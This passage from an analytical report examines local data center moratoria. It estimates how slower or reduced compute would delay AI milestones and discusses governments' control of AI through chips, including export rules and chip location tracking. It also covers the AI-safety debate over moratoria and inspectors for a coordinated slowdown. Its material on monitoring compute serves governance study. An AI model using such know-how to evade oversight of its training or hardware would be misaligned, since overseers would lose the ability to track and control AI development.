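California's experience also suggests that regulation may not calm opponents quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data center laws in September, mainly on disclosure, environmental studies and protection of the grid. Oakland and San Francisco both adopted moratoria in the first half of October. The campaign group Food & Water Watch had counted at least 26 measures passed or proposed in the state since June, according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers*. The laws were weeks old and focused more on information than on payments, so this isn't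 a fair test of whether generous payments would calm opponents.

Developers can also resolve only some of the complaints with money. In a September Pew survey cited by Eurasia Review, half of Americans said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, but 54% said they were mostly bad for the environment and 49% for the quality of life nearby. A developer can pay for extra power lines, but it is harder to compensate people for noise or the loss of a rural landscape. One way to avoid those disputes is to set aside industrial land away from homes, with utilities already in place, as the mayor of Elk Grove Village, Illinois, has proposed. But an executive at the developer NTT told the November event that such parks offer limited value for gigawatt campuses.

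Texas may provide the best test of whether developers can negotiate their way out of a statewide pause. Hinojosa wants them to hire union workers, protect local water supplies, pay for the electrical infrastructure they need and stop using confidentiality agreements to keep projects secret. A hyperscaler could accept all of these conditions and still build. She also wants communities to have "a seat at the table" in deciding whether data centers come at all (The Korea Times, *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens*, 2026). If the legislature turns that into a local veto, Texas counties would gain a power they have mostly lacked, and they would keep it after the pause ended.

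## What slower compute growth would do to AI timelines

If restrictions spread far enough to reduce total compute, AI systems would reach a given level of ability later. But an AI company with 10% fewer chips wouldn't necessarily progress 10% more slowly, because chips contribute to progress in more than one way and the company can choose how to use the ones it has.

### Two routes from compute to capability

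A company can use extra chips to train a larger model. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper on how AI could advance beyond human ability, reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade.

The company can also use the chips for research. Its engineers look for algorithms that achieve the same result with less compute, and they need chips to test their ideas. Anthropic has called these discoveries "compute multipliers" (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Researchers therefore often measure capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

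Nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms improve. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate of about sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from threefold to 60-fold. It is even harder to say how much of this improvement would have happened with fewer chips, and forecasts of a slowdown depend heavily on the answer.

### Why slower compute growth delays distant milestones most

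Forecasters often track AI progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate over roughly the same years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how research compute and time horizon are connected.

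They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective training compute. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, according to this rule:

**growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ∝ (experiment compute)^a ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^b**

Here a measures how much extra research a company gets from extra compute, and b measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If algorithms improve very fast, the difficulty of finding more improvements grows faster than compute, and progress slows. If they improve slowly, compute grows faster than the difficulty, and progress speeds up again. Algorithmic efficiency therefore eventually grows a/b times as fast as experiment compute.

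If experiments and training keep the same shares of research compute, the time horizon grows as follows:

**growth of time horizon = c × (1 + a/b) × growth of research compute**

The constant c is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate c at 0.454, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for a/b at OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as research compute. Halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, whatever the exact values are.

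To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so differences between them come mostly from compute. A single value of c explained about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers used their training compute. But two families are a small sample, and the largest models gained somewhat less than the model predicts.

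The slowdown scenario is based on OpenAI's own spending forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025. OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI then completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than the old trend suggests.

A harder milestone is delayed more because more of the work towards it falls in the slow period. Suppose compute growth halves two years from now, so that each remaining year of progress takes two. A milestone that was three years away has one year of progress left at that point, so it arrives a year late. A milestone that was six years away has four years of progress left, which take eight, so it arrives four years late.

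The delays would be longer if the gains from extra compute are shrinking, as the results for the largest Llama and Qwen models suggest. If the forecast allows for this, AI that can complete one-week tasks with 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

The slowdown in this scenario comes from OpenAI's budget, so the seven-year figure is not an estimate of what local opposition could do. Opposition would have a similar effect only if it lowered the growth rate of compute for years. In the earlier example, permits add six months to every two-year round of investment, which lowers the growth rate by a fifth. Three years of progress would then take three years and nine months. By contrast, a constant 10% shortfall in compute would delay AI progress by only about four to six weeks.

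### What has changed since the forecast

The trend that Whitfill and his co-authors started from is already out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), Faisal cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

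At that rate, AI would complete month-long tasks after two more doublings, around the middle of 2027, and year-long tasks around the middle of 2028. Communities that refuse data centers now could do little to delay either milestone, because most of the refused sites would not have opened by then. They could have more effect on later milestones, if the trend lasts that long.

The faster trend also raises doubts about the model. If the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, a fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 implies that compute's growth rate has nearly doubled too. But METR's study of Anthropic, discussed below, found that progress there sped up though training compute grew no faster. Anthropic is only one company, and METR used a different measure of capability, but the finding suggests that progress tracks compute less closely than it did before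 2025.

OpenAI's plans have also changed, and it may now intend to grow its compute faster than the slow path assumes. Huang described a commitment to 12 GW by 2030, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 2025 forecast because the data centers would also serve customers.

### What a cut in compute would do

A moratorium could also leave companies with fewer chips than they need and no way to add more. In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, cutting a company's research compute to a tenth makes progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to eight times. Research compute here includes compute for experiments, AI agents that do research, and training new models, all of which are cut equally.

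The result compares two companies that reach the same milestone. One then keeps the compute it has, and the other keeps only a tenth of it. Neither gets any more. If k is the size of the cut, the slowdown is approximately:

**slowdown = k^((a + b)/(1 + b))**

Here a and b mean the same as before. The formula follows from treating AI development as one long training run, in which each day's gain depends on the company's hardware multiplied by its software efficiency. A better algorithm makes future training more productive but does not improve training already done.

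With fixed hardware, capability eventually grows at the same rate as software efficiency. If software grows faster, each day's gain gets larger and capability speeds up, and if software grows more slowly, capability slows down. So in both companies:

**growth rate = hardware × software efficiency ÷ capability**

When the two companies have the same capability, the smaller one has 1/k of the larger one's hardware and progresses at 1/N of its speed. For the equation to hold, the smaller company's software must be k/N times as efficient. It reaches the same capability later, and its better algorithms make up for some of the missing hardware.

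Software research at the smaller company is slower for two reasons. It has less compute for experiments, which reduces its research effort by a factor of k^a. It has also already found more of the easy improvements, which makes the next ones harder by a factor of (k/N)^b. Therefore:

**N = k^a × (k/N)^b**

Multiplying both sides by N^b gives N^(1 + b) = k^(a + b), and solving for N gives the formula.

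The AI Futures Model assumes that ten times as much experiment compute increases research effort about 2.5 times, so *a* is about 0.4. Setting *b* to 1.7 then reproduces the median result. The exponent is 2.1 ÷ 2.7, or 0.78, and 10^0.78 is about six. The smaller company's research effort falls by a factor of 2.5. Its software is 10/6, or 1.67, times as efficient, which makes further improvements about 2.4 times harder to find. Multiplying 2.5 by 2.4 gives the same factor of six.

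If improvements never got harder to find, b would be zero and the slowdown would be only 2.5-fold. If they got harder to find extremely quickly, better software could hardly make up for the missing hardware, and the slowdown would be close to tenfold.

Local opposition is unlikely to remove nine-tenths of any company's compute, so the table applies the same exponent to smaller cuts. It shows how much longer a company would need to make what would otherwise be three years of progress. The range uses the exponents implied by the 80% interval.

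| Cut in research compute | Extra time needed | Delay over three years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.6 months | 0.4 to 0.7 months |
| 10% | 9% | 3 months | 2 to 4 months |
| 25% | 25% | 9 months | 6 to 11 months |
| 50% | 71% | 26 months | 16 to 31 months |

These figures are extrapolated from simulations of a tenfold cut, and the exponent may be different for a small one. The formula also assumes that neither company gets more compute. When compute is growing, the delay from a 10% cut stays at four to six weeks instead of reaching three months. The table therefore fits a long national moratorium better than scattered county refusals. Even the 4% loss of American capacity in Rystad's scenario of longer pauses would delay progress by only a little over a month if it lasted three years.

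The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. Under one set of assumptions, the AI Futures Model predicts that AI will automate the programming work in AI research in 2030 and far exceed human ability 16 months later. If compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, automated programming would not arrive until 2039. If growth stopped two years later, automated programming would arrive in March 2031, about a year late, because companies would already have most of the compute they needed. Getting from there to AI far beyond human ability would then take about four years instead of 16 months. Refusals in 2026 mostly affect sites that would have opened in 2028 or later, so their effect would be closer to the second case, but much smaller because compute would keep growing.

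### Taking chips from customers

A company that loses compute doesn't have to cut research by the same proportion, because it can move some chips from serving customers to research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company developing at full speed as using 50% of its compute for capabilities research and 5% for safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes the same share for customers.

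If this company lost a tenth of its chips and took the whole loss from the compute that serves customers, that compute would fall from 45 units to 35, a cut of 22%, and research would continue at full speed. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the value customers get rises with the square root of the compute they use, so they would lose about 12% of that value. The company could keep protecting its research until it had lost 45% of its compute, when none would be left for customers.

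It would probably stop long before that, because customers' payments help finance the next data centers. A company that turned customers away to protect this year's research might have less compute in two years and might lose them to a competitor. Some companies could do the opposite and cut experiments to keep their customers.

Companies would at least have time to prepare. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reports that one AI developer buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips, so it may know about a shortage in 2029 a year or two in advance. Outsiders may also be able to see how it responds, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute and gives a first snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

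Gan's model also makes progress less sensitive to compute. It assumes a company needs four times as much research compute to double the pace of progress at a given level of capability. A 10% cut to research compute would then initially slow progress by about 5%. Gan chose the fourfold figure as an illustration and did not estimate it from data.

### Whether software can advance without more chips

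The strongest evidence that progress can speed up without faster compute growth comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI that helps with research.

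METR also looked for bottlenecks that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as finding no evidence of a significant one, including in compute for training or experiments, but METR said it was not confident in this assessment. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

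If AI can do the work of researchers, software progress might sustain itself even with a fixed number of chips, because better AI would find better algorithms, which would produce still better AI. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes this with a number r, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Once AI has taken over the research, progress accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below one.

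Whitfill and his co-authors assume that compute alone limits research on algorithms, so extra AI researchers make no difference in their model. They also tested a version in which human researchers matter too. In that version, if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would still reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But AI labor could grow much faster than any human staff, so their forecast holds only until AI can keep improving itself without more compute.

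Chips may also matter more as AI takes over research. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may now need to be about ten times as productive for overall progress to double, largely because they still have to test their ideas on chips and the easier ideas run out. In informal surveys, Anthropic's staff report a productivity gain of about 12 times, which fits her estimate, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

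In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more productive researchers give a company a reason to buy more chips for them. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Once he allows for the extra compute Anthropic would have wanted, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, so Anthropic may have had much more compute for experiments. But Tadepalli infers this increase from the company's incentives.

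His formula also shows why automation could make progress more dependent on chips. With human researchers, losing 10% of research compute reduces software progress by about 5%. But AI systems that do research also run on chips. If the number a company can run is proportional to its compute, the formula's exponents add up to one, and a 10% loss of compute reduces software progress by 10%.

The effect of slower compute growth also depends on how well new algorithms carry over from small experiments to large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* calls this a key question in the debate about self-sustaining software progress. If an idea helps only in very large training runs, AI researchers can't discover its value on a few spare chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that developers of the largest models have gained far more from new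 algorithms than developers of small ones. If so, limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

### Which slowdowns anyone could see

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By the formula above, a lasting 10% cut in research compute would lower the 1.9 to about 1.75, well inside that interval. Anthropic would have to lose about a quarter of its research compute for the figure to fall to 1.5, and even then METR could not easily tell whether compute was the cause.

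Time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, would not settle the matter either. The same 10% cut would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to 3.9. Faisal writes that METR's older chart showed a doubling time of about four months, so a change that small could be hard to distinguish from a difference in measurement. METR also warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

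Results can differ even more outside benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal OpenAI data to show that the length of real research tasks the company's AI could finish at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. A shortage of compute may already have been slowing AI down, but the gap could equally be because real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks.

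If opposition delays AI by a month or two, probably nobody will be able to prove it from AI's performance. Small losses of compute would show up more clearly in counts of chips and working data centers. A halt to compute growth lasting several years, or the loss of half of a company's research compute, would be much easier to see.

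## What opposition does to governments' control over AI compute

Local opposition can change where AI compute is and which governments have authority over it, even if it barely changes the total amount. This matters for compute governance, which uses control over AI chips and data centers to monitor, limit or set conditions on AI development. Building a data center abroad instead might delay an AI company by only a few months, but the data center would be under foreign law for as long as it runs.

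### Why governments might control AI through its hardware

Researchers had pointed out by 2018 that compute could be useful for governing AI, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out the argument that people now usually start from. It compares compute with the other things AI developers need: data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and a government can't take the copies back. A chip is a physical object with limited capacity, and whoever holds it can disconnect an unwanted user. Regulators can also count chips and measure their speed. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of chips, in large buildings that need so much power and cooling that outsiders can usually find them.

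Few companies can make advanced AI chips. In early 2024, Nvidia designed more than 90% of data center GPUs, and TSMC manufactured most of the advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government with authority over any of these companies can deny advanced chips to almost any buyer.

Governments could use this control to see who can train powerful models, steer computing power towards safer projects and enforce rules, for example by cutting off a company that breaks them. Sastry and colleagues also list changing the overall pace of AI progress as a possible use, though they disagree about which uses would be wise.

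A satellite image of a data center doesn't show what its computers are doing. To learn that, a government needs reports from the operator, which raises privacy concerns. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government the location and power of their large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

County refusals may affect how easily outsiders can find data centers and how directly a government can deal with the people who run them. They don't weaken the control that Nvidia, TSMC and ASML have over the supply of chips.

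### How far American authority follows a chip

The United States has some authority over chips outside its borders because companies need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export advanced AI chips to many countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, extends this authority to rented computing. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using chips they can't import by renting time on them in a third country.

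Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, most of them under an American arms embargo. The limit is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can also need authorization if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

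The rule also adds license requirements for five countries that BIS considers a high smuggling risk, including Malaysia, but it exempts American companies. An American hyperscaler that replaced a site in Virginia with one in Johor, Malaysia, would not need a license for the chips, though Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it would have to report monthly.

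The rule may be open to legal challenge. BIS used to advise companies that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

A bigger limitation for AI safety is that the rule controls who uses the chips. The law firms' summaries mention no conditions on how an American company trains or tests its models abroad. A future administration could try to add such conditions to export licenses, but that would be a new use of the licenses.

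Officials also need to know where the chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who worked with two colleagues to compare ways of checking a chip's location. They found that only sending an inspector and timing a signal between the chip and a trusted server work well enough at present. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. In each of more than 10 million simulated scenarios, timing caught at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

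Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a layperson's reading of the act's March version, objects that it made inspections optional and did not require them to be random, so a smuggler who knew the inspection date could move the chips back for the day.

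Nvidia has started tracking some chips itself. It will require foreign neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) to use software that can locate its chips for government checks (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, and Nvidia has not said what happens to customers who refuse (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). In standard Nvidia racks, 100,000 GPUs would draw only about 140 MW.

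These controls apply to chips outside the United States. An American company that installs chips in Ohio needs no export license, and the Chip Security Act would not require anyone to track them. If opposition drove a data center abroad, the federal government could therefore track its chips more closely than if it had been built in the United States. But federal agents would need the host government's help to enter a data center in Abu Dhabi, while in Ohio they could enter with a warrant.

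### Whether displaced data centers are harder to control

Andy Masley is a writer who worries about AI risk but disputes many claims about the environmental harm of data centers. He considers it lucky for AI governance that the most capable models currently require a few gigantic campuses. He argues that if opposition scatters computing among smaller buildings, it will be harder to know where companies train these models. If it drives data centers abroad, companies can do more outside American control.

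Moves within the United States don't have this effect, because the federal government has the same authority over AI chips in every state. When xAI expanded from Memphis into Mississippi, state officials there let it run gas turbines without permits. That weakened public control over air pollution, but Congress kept its authority over the chips. A move to federal land would strengthen federal control, because the government would be the landlord and could write conditions into the lease.

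Remote sites are no harder to see from a satellite than suburban ones. Sites with their own power plants may be easier to find, since the plant usually needs an air permit and often a gas pipeline. But when a data center leaves the grid, the government can no longer rely on a utility to record its electricity use or disconnect it in an emergency, because the company controls both the data and the power supply.

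Scattering compute across smaller sites is a more plausible problem, because many restrictions apply only above a certain size, such as the 20 MW in Maine's vetoed bill, which gives developers a reason to build just below the threshold. But it would take more than 60 sites of 20 MW to match Colossus 2, and splitting a training run among them would slow it down. Sastry and colleagues warn that large data centers would be a less reliable sign of AI training if developers learned to train across many sites. So far, though, the largest sites have kept getting bigger.

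Moving compute abroad reduces American control the most. The United States can refuse to license further chips, but it can't easily switch off those already delivered. It regains leverage when the operator wants newer chips, which the Carnegie Endowment's model assumes happens every four years. The UAE, for example, promised to reduce its AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia chips. This leverage would weaken if Chinese companies could supply a good substitute. The campus in Abu Dhabi could also become harder to observe, since Emirati officials have considered underground buildings to protect it from attack.

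Host governments can impose their own controls. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. American counties often learn from a developer how much power a data center will use, but rarely how many chips it will hold.

There is no documented case of a project moving abroad because it was refused in the United States. For now, the loss of control that Masley fears is mostly a reason to worry about wider future restrictions, particularly if several large states block new projects at once.

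### What permits and hearings reveal

Opposition can also make data centers easier to monitor. A developer that needs permission has to describe what it wants to build, and it usually has to produce more documents when the project is contested. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both rely on permits and other public filings for their estimates. For example, because New Mexico's regulators and residents challenged Project Jupiter's air permits, outsiders know how many fuel cells the developers want, how much power the campus would use and how Bloom Energy estimated the emissions.

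In the Texas audit, officials questioned the developers of hundreds of projects at once. Few governments have collected so much information about data centers before they were built, and the audit was this broad only because the governor intervened.

However, these procedures were not meant to monitor AI. A zoning board may learn a building's height, noise and water use without finding out who will use the computers. Developers often apply through shell companies or ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements.

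Even an exact figure for a data center's power gives only a rough idea of its computing capacity, because newer chips do much more work per megawatt and operators can install them years after the last hearing. A government would have to require operators to report updates after the data center opens in order to know its capacity. It would also need access to a company to know which models the company trains there.

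More hearings may also make developers more secretive. Companies already withdraw when they expect to lose a vote, and some may approach officials even later and more quietly next time. The ban on confidentiality agreements that Gina Hinojosa wants in Texas would help outside monitoring more than additional hearings about noise.

### Whether a halt can be traded for rules

A delay could give legislatures time to write rules before the data centers open. The AI Now Institute wants a temporary national moratorium for this reason. It argues that a town can't protect itself alone, because a data center in the next town can raise electricity bills throughout the utility's service area. During the moratorium, states, local governments and utility commissions would adopt protections that apply more widely.

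These would mainly be rules about land, water, pollution and electricity. The pauses in New York and Texas have also led officials to work on these issues, and neither has yet led to a rule on how companies train or test AI models. Delay therefore helps AI governance only if somebody uses the time to work on it.

The national moratorium proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation, which would give the industry a strong reason to accept a law. Delay costs companies so much that they should be willing to accept expensive safety tests and reporting duties to end it. The bill probably won't pass soon, but the same bargain could work in a state with many data center projects.

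A county has much less to offer. It can ask for money or quieter fans, but it can't pass a national AI law, and hundreds of counties with different complaints can't negotiate as a group. Companies would also want protection from conflicting local rules, which only Congress can give them. AI Now Institute's model text for a federal law would rule this out by barring federal agencies from overriding local reviews of land use, water or utilities. That would protect local control but make a deal less attractive to the industry.

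Some people on the left reject moratoria altogether. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls them a strategic blunder that would probably worsen the concentration of wealth they are meant to stop. That could happen if a halt protected companies that already own large data centers from new competitors. Jacobin and, in a sense, the AI Now Institute both want democratic oversight of how AI develops, but they disagree about whether stopping construction helps to achieve it. Brookings also argues that moratoria can't replace oversight.

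### The dispute among people worried about AI risk

People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether to support the backlash. Sanders made the question more pressing in March 2026, when he cited the danger to human life as one reason for his moratorium. He quoted a 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months and called on governments to step in if they refused.

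Critics within the AI safety movement replied that a halt to construction would leave all existing chips running. Companies would spend more on getting better results from them and prepare power supplies for when construction resumed. The critics thought that a year's halt might delay the most capable AI by only months, and that Sanders had not explained how he would use the time. The halt would also not bind China. The critics would prefer an international treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Inspectors would enforce it by monitoring data centers much as they monitor nuclear sites.

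Masley cites an even lower estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who calculated that a one-year ban on data centers in one state probably delays AI by five to ten hours, even if nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. If total computing capacity is delayed by the same amount and doubles every 10 months, the ban reduces it by 0.05% to 0.1%. That is reasonable for a state with few projects but too low for Texas.

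Masley also points out that companies train their most capable models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no refusal that has affected any of them. Restrictions elsewhere would mostly make AI slower or more expensive for customers, so the public would know less about what AI can do while training continued. Even the pause in Memphis covers only new data centers, so Colossus 2 can keep running.

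The critics, who think the popular arguments about water are weak, also fear that politicians will come to see AI safety as another part of left-wing environmentalism and reject later proposals to control compute. Masley adds that voters may regard a construction ban as the toughest possible position on AI, so a politician who supports one could take the credit without regulating the models. He also thinks people who make surprising claims about the future of AI have to be especially careful with simple facts about water.

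Supporters value moratoria for their simplicity. Voters understand them, officials can enforce them, and a company can't easily hide a gigawatt building site. That visibility would also let governments check each other's compliance, so a construction ban might be the basis for the kind of treaty the critics want. An agreement about safe training methods would be much harder to check.

Other supporters make the tactical argument that opponents of data centers have found a way for ordinary people to defeat large technology companies, and that the AI safety movement has few such ways. The movement could join them and ask for something in return. One suggestion is to add a clause on untested AI models to a county's data center ban or a state ballot measure. Courts might well strike the clause down, but voters and officials would have to think about what an untested model is.

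Whether this would work depends partly on why people oppose data centers. Supporters of an alliance believe that fear of job losses and anger at the power of technology companies matter as much as noise and electricity bills. Masley disagrees, citing a Heatmap poll in which very few opponents gave reasons related to AI safety when answering in their own words. These opponents could still be allies, but they might drop their opposition once a developer moved its project or promised to pay for the power lines. They also bring support from both parties. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has backed a moratorium in her state, according to Brookings.

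Some supporters concede that moratoria affect only part of what makes AI capable. Limiting data centers restricts the training of new models and the amount of computing each answer can use. It does much less to restrict the software that developers build around a model, such as tools, stored instructions and programs that check its work. For example, if a model solves a task half the time and a program can reliably tell whether an answer is right, two independent attempts raise the chance of a correct answer to 75% and use no more than about twice the computing. Developers can write such programs with few chips and share them as text.

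But extra attempts use compute too, so a shortage would make this method more expensive. It also works only where someone can reliably check the answer, so a moratorium could still slow AI where people have to judge the results, while progress in programming and mathematics continued.

### Local refusal and a coordinated slowdown

In 2026 staff and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown of a different kind, which the leading developers would carry out together. The details could vary, but such an agreement would work very differently from a series of county votes:

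| | Local refusals | Coordinated slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | County boards, voters and governors | AI companies, or governments acting together |
| Who is bound | Developers that want to build in that place | Every company covered by the agreement |
| What it limits | New buildings, whatever their use | The most capable AI models, including those on existing chips |
| When it takes effect | Mostly after two years or more | As soon as companies stop or slow their work |
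| How it ends | Separately in each place | When the parties agree or the terms are met |

A coordinated slowdown can target the development of dangerous models. Developers could stop training models above some level of ability and still serve customers, run safety research or build data centers for other purposes. A government can also restrict individual models. Masley mentions that the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models, Fable and Mythos, because of their cybersecurity capabilities. A county voting on a data center can't distinguish between models, so its refusal might stop a training site or one that would have handled hospital records.

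Local refusals also affect companies unevenly. A developer that already has its sites loses nothing, while a competitor that needs new ones falls behind, regardless of which is more careful about safety. In a coordinated slowdown, companies would accept limits because their competitors did too. An agreement that left out a leading developer, or China, would have the same weakness as a county ban, since it would limit some competitors and not others.

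A company that has agreed to stop training still has its chips and could resume within a day, perhaps without outsiders noticing. If local refusals had kept it from building a data center, it would need a year or more to catch up. Local refusals therefore don't depend on trusting the company to keep its word, which is probably their greatest advantage over a voluntary agreement. But they are also hard to reverse if a government later wants more computing power, for example to test AI systems or defend against cyberattacks.

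Either kind of slowdown could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. If companies stop training but keep building data centers, they can later use all the new chips at once. If they stop building but keep improving their algorithms, each data center that opens after the halt will produce a more capable model than it would have before. This second jump would be more gradual because construction takes time, but companies might stockpile chips during the halt and install them quickly afterwards. Competitors that had fallen behind, including some that publish their models for anyone to use, could also catch up during the pause.

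A coordinated slowdown would need inspectors who knew not only where each company's data centers were, but also how many chips it had, which models it was training and how quickly its algorithms were improving. METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that a company may allow outsiders to examine some of this, though Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published version. Permit records would at least give inspectors a list of large sites to start from, but the list would be less complete if local opposition had led developers to build smaller data centers or to go abroad.
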